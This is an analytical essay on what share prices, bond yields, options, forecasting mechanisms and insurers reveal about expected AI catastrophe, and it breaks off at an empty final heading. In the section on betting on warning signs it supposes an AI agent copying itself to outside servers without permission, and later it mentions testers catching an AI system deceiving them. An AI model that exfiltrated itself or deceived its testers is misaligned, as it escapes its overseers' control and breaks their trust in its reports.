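On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. By the end of the day, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had fallen about 12%, while shares in the other three main shuttle contractors had fallen about 2% to 3%. In June, a presidential commission concluded that a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters had failed.

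In a 2003 paper, Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin studied stock trading on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Thiokol, which made the booster that failed, lost about $200 million in market value that day, roughly what the accident eventually cost the company. Maloney and Mulherin found no sign that insiders had been selling, and they couldn't establish how the information got into the price. This single case is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random guess among the four main shuttle contractors would have been right a quarter of the time.

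Still, Thiokol's own engineers knew of the danger. The night before the Challenger launch, they had argued against it because cold weather could stop the seals from working.

In 1954, Armen Alchian tried to identify the secret fuel of the new hydrogen bomb while working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He looked at the share prices of companies that produced the metals it might contain and concluded that it was lithium. RAND confiscated and destroyed his paper. The economist Joseph Newhard repeated the analysis in 2014 and found that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose 48% within three weeks of a bomb test on March 1, 1954, and 461% over the year.

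The government was buying lithium, and the people who sold it knew that. In both cases, the price reflected a fact that someone already knew. Prices can similarly reflect a future event if it depends on a decision that a few people are already making. Justin Wolfers, another participant in the discussion of Ferguson's paper, said that the prices of options that pay only after very large falls in share prices had closely followed a prediction market on whether the United States would go to war with Iraq.

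A market might expose a dangerous AI system in the same way if the company's engineers knew it had failed a safety test. But no engineer knows the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next twenty years.

### The peso problem

Prices for rare disasters can also look wrong for years even when they are right. Mexico held its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar from 1954, yet in the early 1970s peso deposits still paid more interest than dollar deposits. Investors were demanding compensation for a devaluation that did not come until 1976, when the government let the peso float and it lost more than a third of its value. Economists call this situation a "peso problem".

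If the peso had a 5% chance each year of losing 40% of its value, investors should have demanded about two percentage points of extra interest. There would have been a 32% chance of no devaluation in all 22 years, and in that case the extra interest would have looked like a mistake that investors repeated every year.

Prices that understate the risk of a disaster look accurate until the disaster happens, as Bob's forecasts did in quiet years. In early July 1914, investors who had ignored the risk of a great war for thirty years had been making money.

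The peso problem can also be used as an excuse, since anyone defending a high price can claim that the disaster just hasn't happened yet. Each quiet year weakens the excuse, and it weakens faster when the price implies a higher risk. This makes some estimates of catastrophe risk testable.

### Catastrophe odds from share prices

Even a contract that insures against a single named disaster can be hard to convert into odds. In the spring of 2008, insuring US government debt against default for ten years cost about 0.15% a year. If a default would wipe out the debt and the insurer was certain to pay, that price implied about a 1.5% chance of default over the decade. Larry Summers argued in the discussion of Ferguson's paper that the same price could imply a 9% chance if bondholders would recover half their money and the insurer had only a one-third chance of being able to pay.

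Shares don't insure against a specific event, so economists need a model to infer the odds of a disaster from them. When Hanson doubted that extinction was likely, he relied on a calculation from *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes* (Pindyck and Wang, 2009). In the paper's model, shocks hit the economy at random, and each destroys a random fraction of the economy's capital, which includes skills and know-how as well as buildings and machines. Pindyck and Wang estimated the frequency and size of the shocks from how much monthly American share returns varied, how lopsided they were, and how often they were extreme.

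The answer was a shock about every 1.4 years, destroying 4% of capital on average. The yearly rate of shocks that destroy at least a fraction L is:

rate = 0.734 × (1 − L)^23.17

The historical record gives a different picture. Robert Barro and José Ursúa counted falls of at least 10% in consumption or output per person in up to 36 countries and found them in 3.8% of years. Barro and Tao Jin estimated how the sizes of such falls were distributed, using the same kind of formula. Combining the two gives:

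rate = 0.038 × ((1 − L) / 0.9)^6.27

| Loss of at least | Yearly chance, from American share returns | Yearly chance, from the historical record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1 in 13 million | 0.1% |

Share returns imply more small disasters than history does, and far fewer large ones. Hanson's figure of 1.6 in 100,000 for a loss of half the capital within two centuries follows correctly from the share-return estimate. His alternative figure of 85% does not follow from the historical record, because he combined Barro and Jin's number, which describes only falls of at least 10%, with Pindyck and Wang's rate of 0.734 for shocks of any size. Using the matching rate of 0.038 gives a chance of about 17% over two centuries, which is still about 10,000 times the share-return estimate.

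The first formula implies about four shocks of 10% or more between 1947 and 2008, the period used to estimate it, but Pindyck and Wang say there were none. They argue that rare events might not appear in the data, which is the peso problem again. That is reasonable for losses of 15% or more, because the formula gives a 35% chance of seeing none in 62 years. For losses of 10% or more, the chance is only 2%, so the formula probably overstates how often such losses happen.

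The formula misses large disasters that don't follow the pattern of small ones, as Hanson acknowledged. It also reveals little about what speculators foresaw, because the frequency and size of the shocks are estimated from how share returns behaved in a period without a catastrophe. These estimates would be much the same whether investors were terrified of nuclear war or had never thought about it. Pindyck and Wang use what investors were willing to pay only afterwards, when they estimate risk aversion from the extra return on shares.

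Overcoming Bias challenges anyone who disagrees to buy options that pay off in huge disasters. The prices of such options are a better guide to what investors fear, because buyers pay them in advance. In *Disasters implied by equity index options*, Backus, Chernov and Martin (2009) used option prices to confirm that extreme events matter for share returns, but found that the prices imply "a more modest distribution of them" than models based on historical disasters do.

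This gives Hanson some support, though the historical estimates may be too high for the United States. American consumption per person fell by 10% or more only twice in 137 years, a rate of 1.5% a year, and many of the disasters in the international sample came from the two world wars and the Great Depression. An investor in 1950 had to decide whether America's future would resemble its own past or that of Germany and Japan. If she chose America's past, she would have paid much less for disaster insurance, and she could not have learned from anything that has happened since whether she was right.

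## What do bond and share prices say about AI?

The share returns that Pindyck and Wang used end in 2008, before most investors had given AI much thought. Economists studying what investors expect from AI have mostly looked at long-term interest rates instead. Today's price of a bond that pays out in 30 years depends on how much investors expect to need the money then, and AI could change that a great deal.

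The usual starting point is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive to enjoy it. The term σ is relative risk aversion, which in the standard model also determines how willing people are to put off consumption. If σ is 1, someone who expects to consume 2% more next year and discounts the future by 1% a year will lend only at a real rate of 3% or more.

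Chow, Halperin and Mazlish based their January 2023 argument about AI and interest rates on this rule. If AI made the economy grow by 30% a year, g would be 30% and, with the other numbers above, the real rate would be 31%. If AI threatened to kill everyone, ρ would rise, and so would r.

An investor would pay almost nothing for a long-term bond whether she expected AI to cause explosive growth or human extinction. Suppose the bond pays $1 in 30 years, and AI raises growth to 30% a year, starting ten years from now. When the bond pays, people will be more than 200 times as rich as they are today, so with σ equal to 1, the dollar is worth less than half a cent to her today. If AI kills everyone in ten years, the dollar is worth nothing to her.

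### The 2023 estimates and today's rates

To quantify this, Chow and colleagues used researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra put the chance of its arrival at 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year after that, or about 63% over 30 years. Chow and colleagues assumed that the technology would cause extinction in 15% of cases and 30% economic growth in the rest.

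Without transformative AI, their model gave a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. With it, the rate was 5.9%. The chance of extinction hardly mattered. When they assumed that AI would certainly be safe, the rate was 5.8%, and when they assumed that it would certainly kill everyone, the rate was 6.3%. The assumed arrival date mattered much more:

| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
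|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (the baseline) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI within ten years was very unlikely.

Rates have risen since then. In August 2026 the US government sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reports a ten-year real yield of 2.95% in early December.

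The same model and yield imply different chances for AI depending on the comparison. The model's rate without AI was 2.8%, so a yield of 2.97% leaves only 0.2 points for AI, which corresponds to a chance of about 4% by 2043. But the model was already too high in 2022, when it gave 2.8% and the actual yield was 1.6%. If we instead use the 1.4-point rise in the yield since then, the chance is about 25%.

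The second calculation also assumes that AI caused the entire rise, which is surely wrong. TipsWatch attributes most of the 2026 increase to an inflation shock, although *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that the rise in ten-year yields after February was mostly in real rates. Basil Halperin, one of the three authors of the 2023 argument, pointed to another cause in a March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers, which probably raises rates whether or not their investments in AI pay off.

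Halperin still thought that interest rates ruled out the most extreme expectations, such as 30% growth within a few years. But he said that growth of 5% a year, though astounding by recent standards, would be hard to detect in rates.

### How well do rates track growth and extinction?

Chow and colleagues have revised the paper several times, and the later versions focus on whether growth raises interest rates. Earlier researchers had often found a weak or negative relationship. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) attribute this to how those researchers estimated real rates, by subtracting a guess about inflation based on past inflation from nominal rates. They instead used inflation-protected bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries, and found that real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth. The June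 2026 version reaches a similar conclusion, according to Andrews and Farboodi.

In theory, the prospect of transformative AI does not always raise interest rates. If people care only about having more than their neighbors, growth that lifts everyone gives them no reason to save less. People might even save more if they expect AI to produce things that no amount of money can buy now, such as a drug that adds twenty years to their lives. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that "economic growth" is not one thing. If AI might bring either a boom or a slump, people may also save more to protect themselves from the slump, which lowers rates.

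Neither of the first two exceptions applies to extinction. In every model that Chow and colleagues examine, a higher risk of death raises real rates. Researchers have hardly tested this link, and the best evidence Chow and colleagues found is about individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

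These studies show that people plan less for a future they don't expect to see, but not that bond prices would reflect a shared fear of extinction. A Huntington's patient is one saver among millions, and her bank expects to exist in 40 years.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

Andrews and Farboodi asked whether interest rates move when news about AI arrives, rather than whether they are high. Their July 2026 paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors think AI could transform the economy, a release that changes their expectations should change the price of a 20-year government bond, even though the bond has no direct connection to AI.

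Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The Ramsey rule suggests they should have risen if the releases made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the average release, perhaps partly because some outsiders had early access. The evaluator METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

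Bond yields change every day for many reasons, so the paper needs to show that these declines weren't a coincidence. One test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and checks how often they produce a change as large. Another keeps the real dates but shifts the history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. This second test allows for one company's release prompting another's, but it needs data from long after each release, so it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

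Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news from bad, using a question about when somebody will build a general AI system on Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table shows how often chance alone would produce changes as large as those they found, after adjusting for the number of bonds they tested.

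| Test and window | All 30 releases | 17 "faster" releases | 13 "slower" releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates, 15 trading days either side | 4% | 0.7% | 98% |
| Shifted yields, 15 trading days either side | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Random dates, 30 trading days either side | 13% | 4% | 74% |
| Shifted yields, 30 trading days either side | 15% | 12% | 100% |

Yields showed clear declines only around releases that made forecasters expect faster progress. A third test compared how the releases ranked by movement in the Metaculus forecast with how they ranked by movement in yields. In the shorter window, the two rankings were strongly related for long-term bonds, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-protected bonds. In the longer window, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

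Other events at the same time could explain the result. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when investors were buying government bonds for safety. When Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates, the result did not reverse, though leaving out some combinations made it statistically insignificant. The result also held, at least for longer maturities, when they controlled for economic news, share-price volatility and the mood of newspaper articles.

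I find the evidence that yields fell fairly convincing over three weeks and much less so over six. But if investors judge AI progress correctly beforehand, yields shouldn't fall around the average release, because good and bad surprises ought to cancel out. Either the sample contains an unusual run of surprises, or investors kept underestimating AI for three years. The second possibility fits the record of professional forecasters, who also expected too little progress.

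### What the decline would mean if everyone were alike

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the decline with a model in which everyone can insure against every risk, so one typical investor can represent the whole economy. To separate AI's long-run effects from what happens in the next few years, they look at the interest rates investors accept today for lending that begins in ten years. These rates fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release, relative to other dates.

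In the Ramsey rule, that decline has to come from σg or from ρ. If it all comes from growth and σ is 2, investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by half of 0.098, or about 0.05 points. If it all comes from ρ, they lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points.

Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower rates, but it should lower them more on longer loans. Someone who is unsure whether growth will be 1% or 5% is much less sure how rich people will be in 20 years than in 11. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no difference between longer and shorter loans in how much rates fell.

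Added up over 30 releases, the remaining explanations require changes in belief that seem far too large. Under the first, investors cut expected consumption growth by about 1.5 points a year, which is most of the normal growth rate. Under the second, they cut their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points. They would have had to believe, before most of them had heard of ChatGPT, that extinction or unlimited abundance had at least a 2.9% chance of arriving every year from the 2030s on. They would also have had to become less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of abundance, every time AI improved faster than expected.

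Another problem with the extinction reading is that the ratio between the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds also moved at longer maturities. As noted earlier, a change in the odds of extinction can't move that ratio.

People have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same finding. The 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* covered only releases in 2023 and 2024 and already reported that yields fell. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract and answered the title's question with "No." The 2026 version concludes that investors do seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because bond prices react to AI news at all.

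### Good news for shareholders, lower rates for savers

Several economists have tried to explain how good news about AI could lower interest rates. Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops the assumption that everyone is alike. In his baseline case, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero, and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

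AI may move wealth toward people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds may get poorer. Suppose a saver who lives on wages expects her consumption to grow by 2% a year. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, she wants a 3% return on her bonds. If she comes to expect that AI will lower her wages and shrink her consumption by 1% a year, she will accept a return of zero, even if the economy as a whole is growing faster than ever.

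Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2023, arguing that prices depend mostly on people with money. If a small elite expected to become very rich, its members would borrow against their future wealth and push interest rates up. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everybody. Their reply works if the future rich can and want to borrow on a large scale. It works less well if lenders won't accept expected wealth as collateral, or if the rich save most of what they gain. Ricardo Caballero has proposed a model of the second case, in which an AI boom enriches households that save a large part of any extra wealth, and their savings lower interest rates.

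Results like these depend heavily on the model's assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy where each household's share of future AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In this model, the expectation of AI raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that if AI makes the economy grow faster, tax revenue rises and the US government becomes more likely to repay its debts comfortably, so investors accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found few signs of this. The price of insurance against a US government default mostly behaved as it did on other dates. Corporate bond yields also fell after good news about AI, by at least as much as government yields, which wouldn't happen if only the government had become safer. But the news might have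 made corporate borrowers safer too, so this doesn't settle the question.

Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell when companies released closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, but rose when they released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would fit Maresca's 2026 explanation if closed models mainly enrich shareholders while open ones spread the gains more widely. But the difference could be due to chance, because dividing a few dozen releases into smaller groups makes accidental patterns more likely. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly make open models, the decline in yields after good news was weaker but still there.

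In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the fund manager PIMCO also expects AI to lower rates for some years even if it raises long-run growth. PIMCO sells bond funds, which gain when rates fall.

The table summarizes the effect that each belief about AI would have on long-term real yields, other things being equal.

| What investors come to believe | Yields |
|---|---|
| AI will soon make nearly everybody much richer | Rise |
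| AI may soon kill everyone | Rise |
| Companies will borrow far more to build data centers | Rise |
| AI will disappoint, and growth will be slow | Fall |
| AI will enrich shareholders and reduce wages | Fall |
| AI will raise tax revenue and make government debt safer | Fall |
| AI may cause a terrible disaster that most people survive | Fall |

An investor who is delighted about AI and one who is terrified of it could both be buying the same bond.

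### AI shares as insurance

Share prices seem a more natural place to look. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and expected to invest about twice that in 2026. It argues that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match, so somebody must expect enormous profits.

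But a company's share price can rise because investors are afraid of its product. Andrew Chen argues this in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which Andrews and Farboodi discuss. Suppose a household thinks there's a 10% chance that AI will destroy its earnings and halve its consumption. An AI company's shares would be worth $200 each if that happened and $100 if it didn't, so their expected value is $110.

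If the household has a risk aversion of 4, a dollar is worth 16 times as much to it after its consumption has halved. If households like this one set the price, and we ignore interest, the shares sell for:

(0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × 16 × $200) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 16) = $164

The buyers think there's a 10% chance of disaster and want to be compensated if it happens. An analyst who ignored the value of this insurance would mistake them for optimists who see a 64% chance of the company doubling in value. If the buyers put the chance of disaster at 20%, the price would rise to $180.

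This insurance works only in disasters that the company, the stock exchange and the shareholder all survive, and many people who fear for their jobs own few shares. Price movements around the release dates also give the insurance explanation little support. If each advance in AI made people seek protection, the prices of both bonds and AI shares should rise. Bond prices rose, but the S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI companies, mostly moved as they did on other dates.

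Share prices are also an ambiguous signal, because expecting either faster growth or extinction can lower them. A simple rule values the stock market at its yearly dividends divided by (r − g). With ρ at 1%, σ at 2 and growth of 2%, r is 5% and shares are worth 33 times their dividends. If growth doubles to 4%, r rises to 9% and shares fall to 20 times dividends, because investors who expect to be rich care less about future profits. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 1% yearly chance of extinction, r rises to 6% and shares fall to 25 times dividends.

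Extinction would reduce the value of every company, including supermarkets. So comparing AI companies' share prices with those of other companies, the method that worked with the space shuttle's contractors, can't show how likely investors think extinction is.

### What investors said in September 2026

That month, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives." A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026). The warnings came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors were trying to decide what the company was worth.

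Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked several people on Wall Street whether AI doomerism concerned them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings company S&P, said no and that it didn't usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focusing on revenue. He thought talk of extinction could even help AI companies, because governments and businesses would feel obliged to spend money on AI to defend themselves. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions varied widely, and some investors feared the warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in the company.

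Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, said he worried much more about an operational or security failure. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

These remarks come from four people, and analysts aren't necessarily the ones risking money. But the remarks are what we should expect if investors care only about outcomes in which they can spend their profits. Malek's concern about a CrowdStrike-style failure should still affect an individual company's share price, since its shareholders would survive to bear the loss.

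By Singh's argument, if fear of AI increases spending on AI, more worry about extinction could raise Anthropic's share price relative to a supermarket chain's. Worry about a smaller accident that Anthropic might have to pay for would lower it.

### Looking for catastrophe in interest rates

Interest rates provide some information about growth. Researchers have tested the link in many countries, and people who foresee faster growth can profit from it and spend the money. With real rates near 3%, it would be very surprising if investors as a group thought that 30% annual growth was likely within ten years and that most people would share in it.

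Drawing conclusions about catastrophe is much harder, partly because different catastrophes have opposite effects on interest rates. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the one-year rate by about one percentage point. But the risk of a disaster that people survive makes safe bonds more valuable, which lowers the rate. With risk aversion of 4, a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that cuts consumption by 30% lowers it by about three points.

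Suppose investors came to believe that AI had a 3% chance of killing everyone each year and a 1% chance of causing a survivable disaster of that kind. The two effects on the interest rate would almost exactly cancel, so the rate would be about the same as if investors saw no risk from AI, even though they expected a 4% chance of catastrophe each year.

Even without this cancellation, most estimates of extinction risk would have too small an effect on interest rates to detect. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' middle range ran from 0.25% to 12%. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, a 0.25% chance of extinction would add about 0.003 percentage points to real interest rates, and a 12% chance would add about 0.16. The difference between those effects is about half the rise in the ten-year real yield between November 6 and November 16, 2026, when it went from 2.63% to 2.92%, according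 to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

A 10% chance of extinction within a decade would be easier to notice, because it would add about one percentage point to yields. But the ordinary 30-year Treasury yield rose by that much between late February and early October 2026, according to figures in Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), and analysts had many explanations unrelated to extinction.

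## Can better-designed bets supply the missing feedback?

A bet on extinction never pays, and interest rates are too imprecise to show what investors think of the risk. Several researchers have therefore proposed bets that settle earlier, on something other than the catastrophe. Each proposal relies on an assumption linking what settles the bet to the risk.

### Betting on warning signs

The simplest substitute is an event that would probably come before a catastrophe. An exchange could list contracts on incidents (an AI agent causes a blackout), capability thresholds (an AI system passes a certain test) or policy triggers (a government orders a company to shut a system down). In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives odds on such questions, many of them adapted from Manifold. For example, Khoja gives an 85% chance that an AI system would score over 90% on the programming test SWE-Bench Verified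 by the end of August 2026.

These contracts settle on time, but a forecast of catastrophe has two parts, and they test only one of them:

chance of catastrophe = chance of the sign × chance of catastrophe if it appears + chance of no sign × chance of catastrophe without it

Suppose the sign is an AI agent copying itself to outside servers without permission. People would survive the catastrophe, so Ann and Bob can bet on it too.

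| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sign appears | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it appears | 40% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 2% | 0.1% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 5.8% | 0.7% |

If Ann and Bob have equal money and logarithmic utility, a contract on the catastrophe trades at 3.2 cents. Suppose they first bet on ten similar signs, and Ann gives each a 10% chance of appearing while Bob gives each 30%. If three appear, Bob ends up with about 4.6 times as much money as Ann, and the catastrophe contract falls to 1.6 cents.

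The price has halved, yet none of the ten bets tested whether such signs lead to catastrophe. Bob may be completely wrong about that link. If Ann had instead accepted his better estimate of the sign's probability and kept her own view of what follows from it, her estimate of the probability of catastrophe would have risen to 13.4%. If their wealth had not changed, the contract's price would have risen to about 7 cents.

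An exchange could try to price the link with a conditional contract, which refunds everybody if the sign doesn't appear. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets have been slow to offer these, partly because refunds are a nuisance and partly because sports bets attract more customers. Nobody could collect on "Yes" in a conditional contract on catastrophe until a catastrophe happened. Conditional contracts would work better for a link between two survivable events, such as failed safety tests and later accidents.

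Conditional prices can also mislead people about cause and effect. In Alexander's example, voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy could follow a Democratic win without being caused by it. Similarly, a government would be most likely to shut down an AI system that already looked dangerous. A contract on disaster given a shutdown could therefore have a higher price than one on disaster given no shutdown, even if shutdowns prevent disasters.

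### Paying people according to a later forecast

A market could also do without the outcome altogether. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that uses its own last forecast as the answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each one, the market closes with some fixed probability. If the last forecast is r, somebody who moved the market from q₀ to q₁ receives an amount proportional to:

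r × log(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))

Suppose Ann moves the forecast from 5% to 15%, and the market multiplies this number by $100. She gains $13 if the final forecast is 20% and loses $5 if it is 5%.

The last forecaster's estimate stands in for the truth because she has seen every earlier forecast. If Ann reports honestly and later forecasters believe her, her best guess of the last forecast is her own estimate. But she has a reason to exaggerate, because the last forecaster will partly follow her, and two confident forecasts that roughly agree pay more than two uncertain ones that match exactly. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by paying the last few forecasters a flat fee, so that several people always come between Ann and the one whose forecast determines her pay. Their independent information outweighs her exaggeration.

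The number of people needed depends on how much each one knows. Suppose every forecaster has a private clue that points the right way 72% of the time. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, about 38 forecasters are enough to guarantee that a false report shifts the final forecast Ann expects by at most one percentage point. If the clues are right only 57% of the time, which seems generous for clues about AI catastrophe, about 270 forecasters are needed.

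Honest reporting also requires everyone to start from the same beliefs, care only about their average winnings, and have information that is independent of other people's, given the true answer. People who forecast the risk of extinction from AI don't start from the same beliefs. In a group of optimists and pessimists, Ann's pay would depend on whether an optimist or a pessimist came last.

The independence condition matters even more. Suppose ten forecasters in a row have read the same report, which should triple the odds of a disaster, and each thinks she is the only one who has read it. The first moves the forecast from 1% to 2.9%, where it should stay because the others have no new information. But each of them triples the odds again, and the tenth forecast is 99.8%. If that is the last forecast, everyone paid according to it makes a profit. On an ordinary exchange, most of them would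 lose heavily if the disaster didn't happen.

Srinivasan and colleagues show that people can't profit by all repeating the same number, because the market pays only for changes to the previous forecast. But this doesn't prevent everybody from sincerely making the same mistake.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also cautions that the design assumes traders don't care about the outcome and that their forecasts don't affect it. A company afraid of regulation might trade at a loss to keep the forecast low. The paper also calls the last trader "extremely powerful."

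There is little evidence that such markets work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. Its prices correctly predicted 75% of the results. The replications took longer than expected, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had thought they were betting on the replications, so the result doesn't show that a market works when people know it will settle on its own price. The review calls such a market a bubble with no fundamental value. Srinivasan and colleagues say that testing their design on real people is the most important next step.

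Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, try to base the answer on something other than traders' opinions. Traders submit evidence as well as bets, and once enough has accumulated, the market settles by a lottery weighted toward the answer with the most support. The design is meant for questions such as which of two language models is better at a task, where each piece of evidence is a test question that a model gets right or wrong. Evidence about catastrophe is harder to count. If testers catch an AI system deceiving them, Ann would submit that as evidence of danger and Bob as evidence that testing works.

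### Predicting another group's answers

Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have tested a simpler version of the same idea on people. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which organizers split skilled forecasters into two separate groups. Each forecaster earns more the closer she comes to the other group's median answer.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and in each case nobody would gain by being the only one to change. If everybody knows that at least one of them always does the serious work, and expects serious work to lead to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

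Both assumptions are demanding. The first is reasonable for forecasters with strong records. The second is again the common starting point, and the method could fail on AI because of it. Somebody who thinks the other group is too relaxed about extinction should report a lower number than she believes. Karger and colleagues reply that this strategy stops working if the other group has a strong record of accuracy, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

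Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast things like COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to what happened, and another based on how closely they matched a panel of superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both did better than people who had no incentive to be accurate. The second group did slightly worse when the researchers scored the whole range of possible values that people gave.

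This is good evidence that people work just as hard when another group's answer decides their pay. It's weaker evidence about distant catastrophes, because the participants were trying to match superforecasters, who were more accurate than they were, on questions where anyone can look up the latest figures. If the superforecasters had all made the same mistake, the scoring would have rewarded participants for copying it.

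Reciprocal scoring can handle questions that a market can't. In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government immediately imposed a particular policy, such as a mask mandate. Nobody could settle a bet on the effects of a policy the government didn't adopt. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for forecasts of extinction risk too, as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

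### What insurers will cover in late 2026

Insurers can't wait for a catastrophe either. They have to set a premium now or refuse coverage, and in 2026 many have been refusing. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to other people, and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers data on AI risk, says they are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

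Most insurers still don't mention AI in their policies, which could lead to disputes over claims, Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Exclusions may also cause disputes. Companies now use AI to write advertisements and screen job applicants, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects fights over which losses arise from it. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

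Some companies do sell AI coverage. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a few specialty insurers and many start-ups beginning to fill the gap in coverage. Trout works for one of the start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

These insurers will get feedback on ordinary harms, such as copyright claims and lawsuits over what chatbots tell people. Catastrophes are different, partly because one could hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim every year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and almost never more than $20 million. If all the companies rely on one AI model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. A white paper by Privcore concludes that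 such harms may not meet the usual criteria for being insurable.

An insurer might exclude a disaster because it considers the risk high, because it has no idea how high the risk is, or because no premium its customers would pay is enough for it to take on a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. So we can't tell from an exclusion how likely the insurer thinks the disaster is.

### A bond against AI disasters

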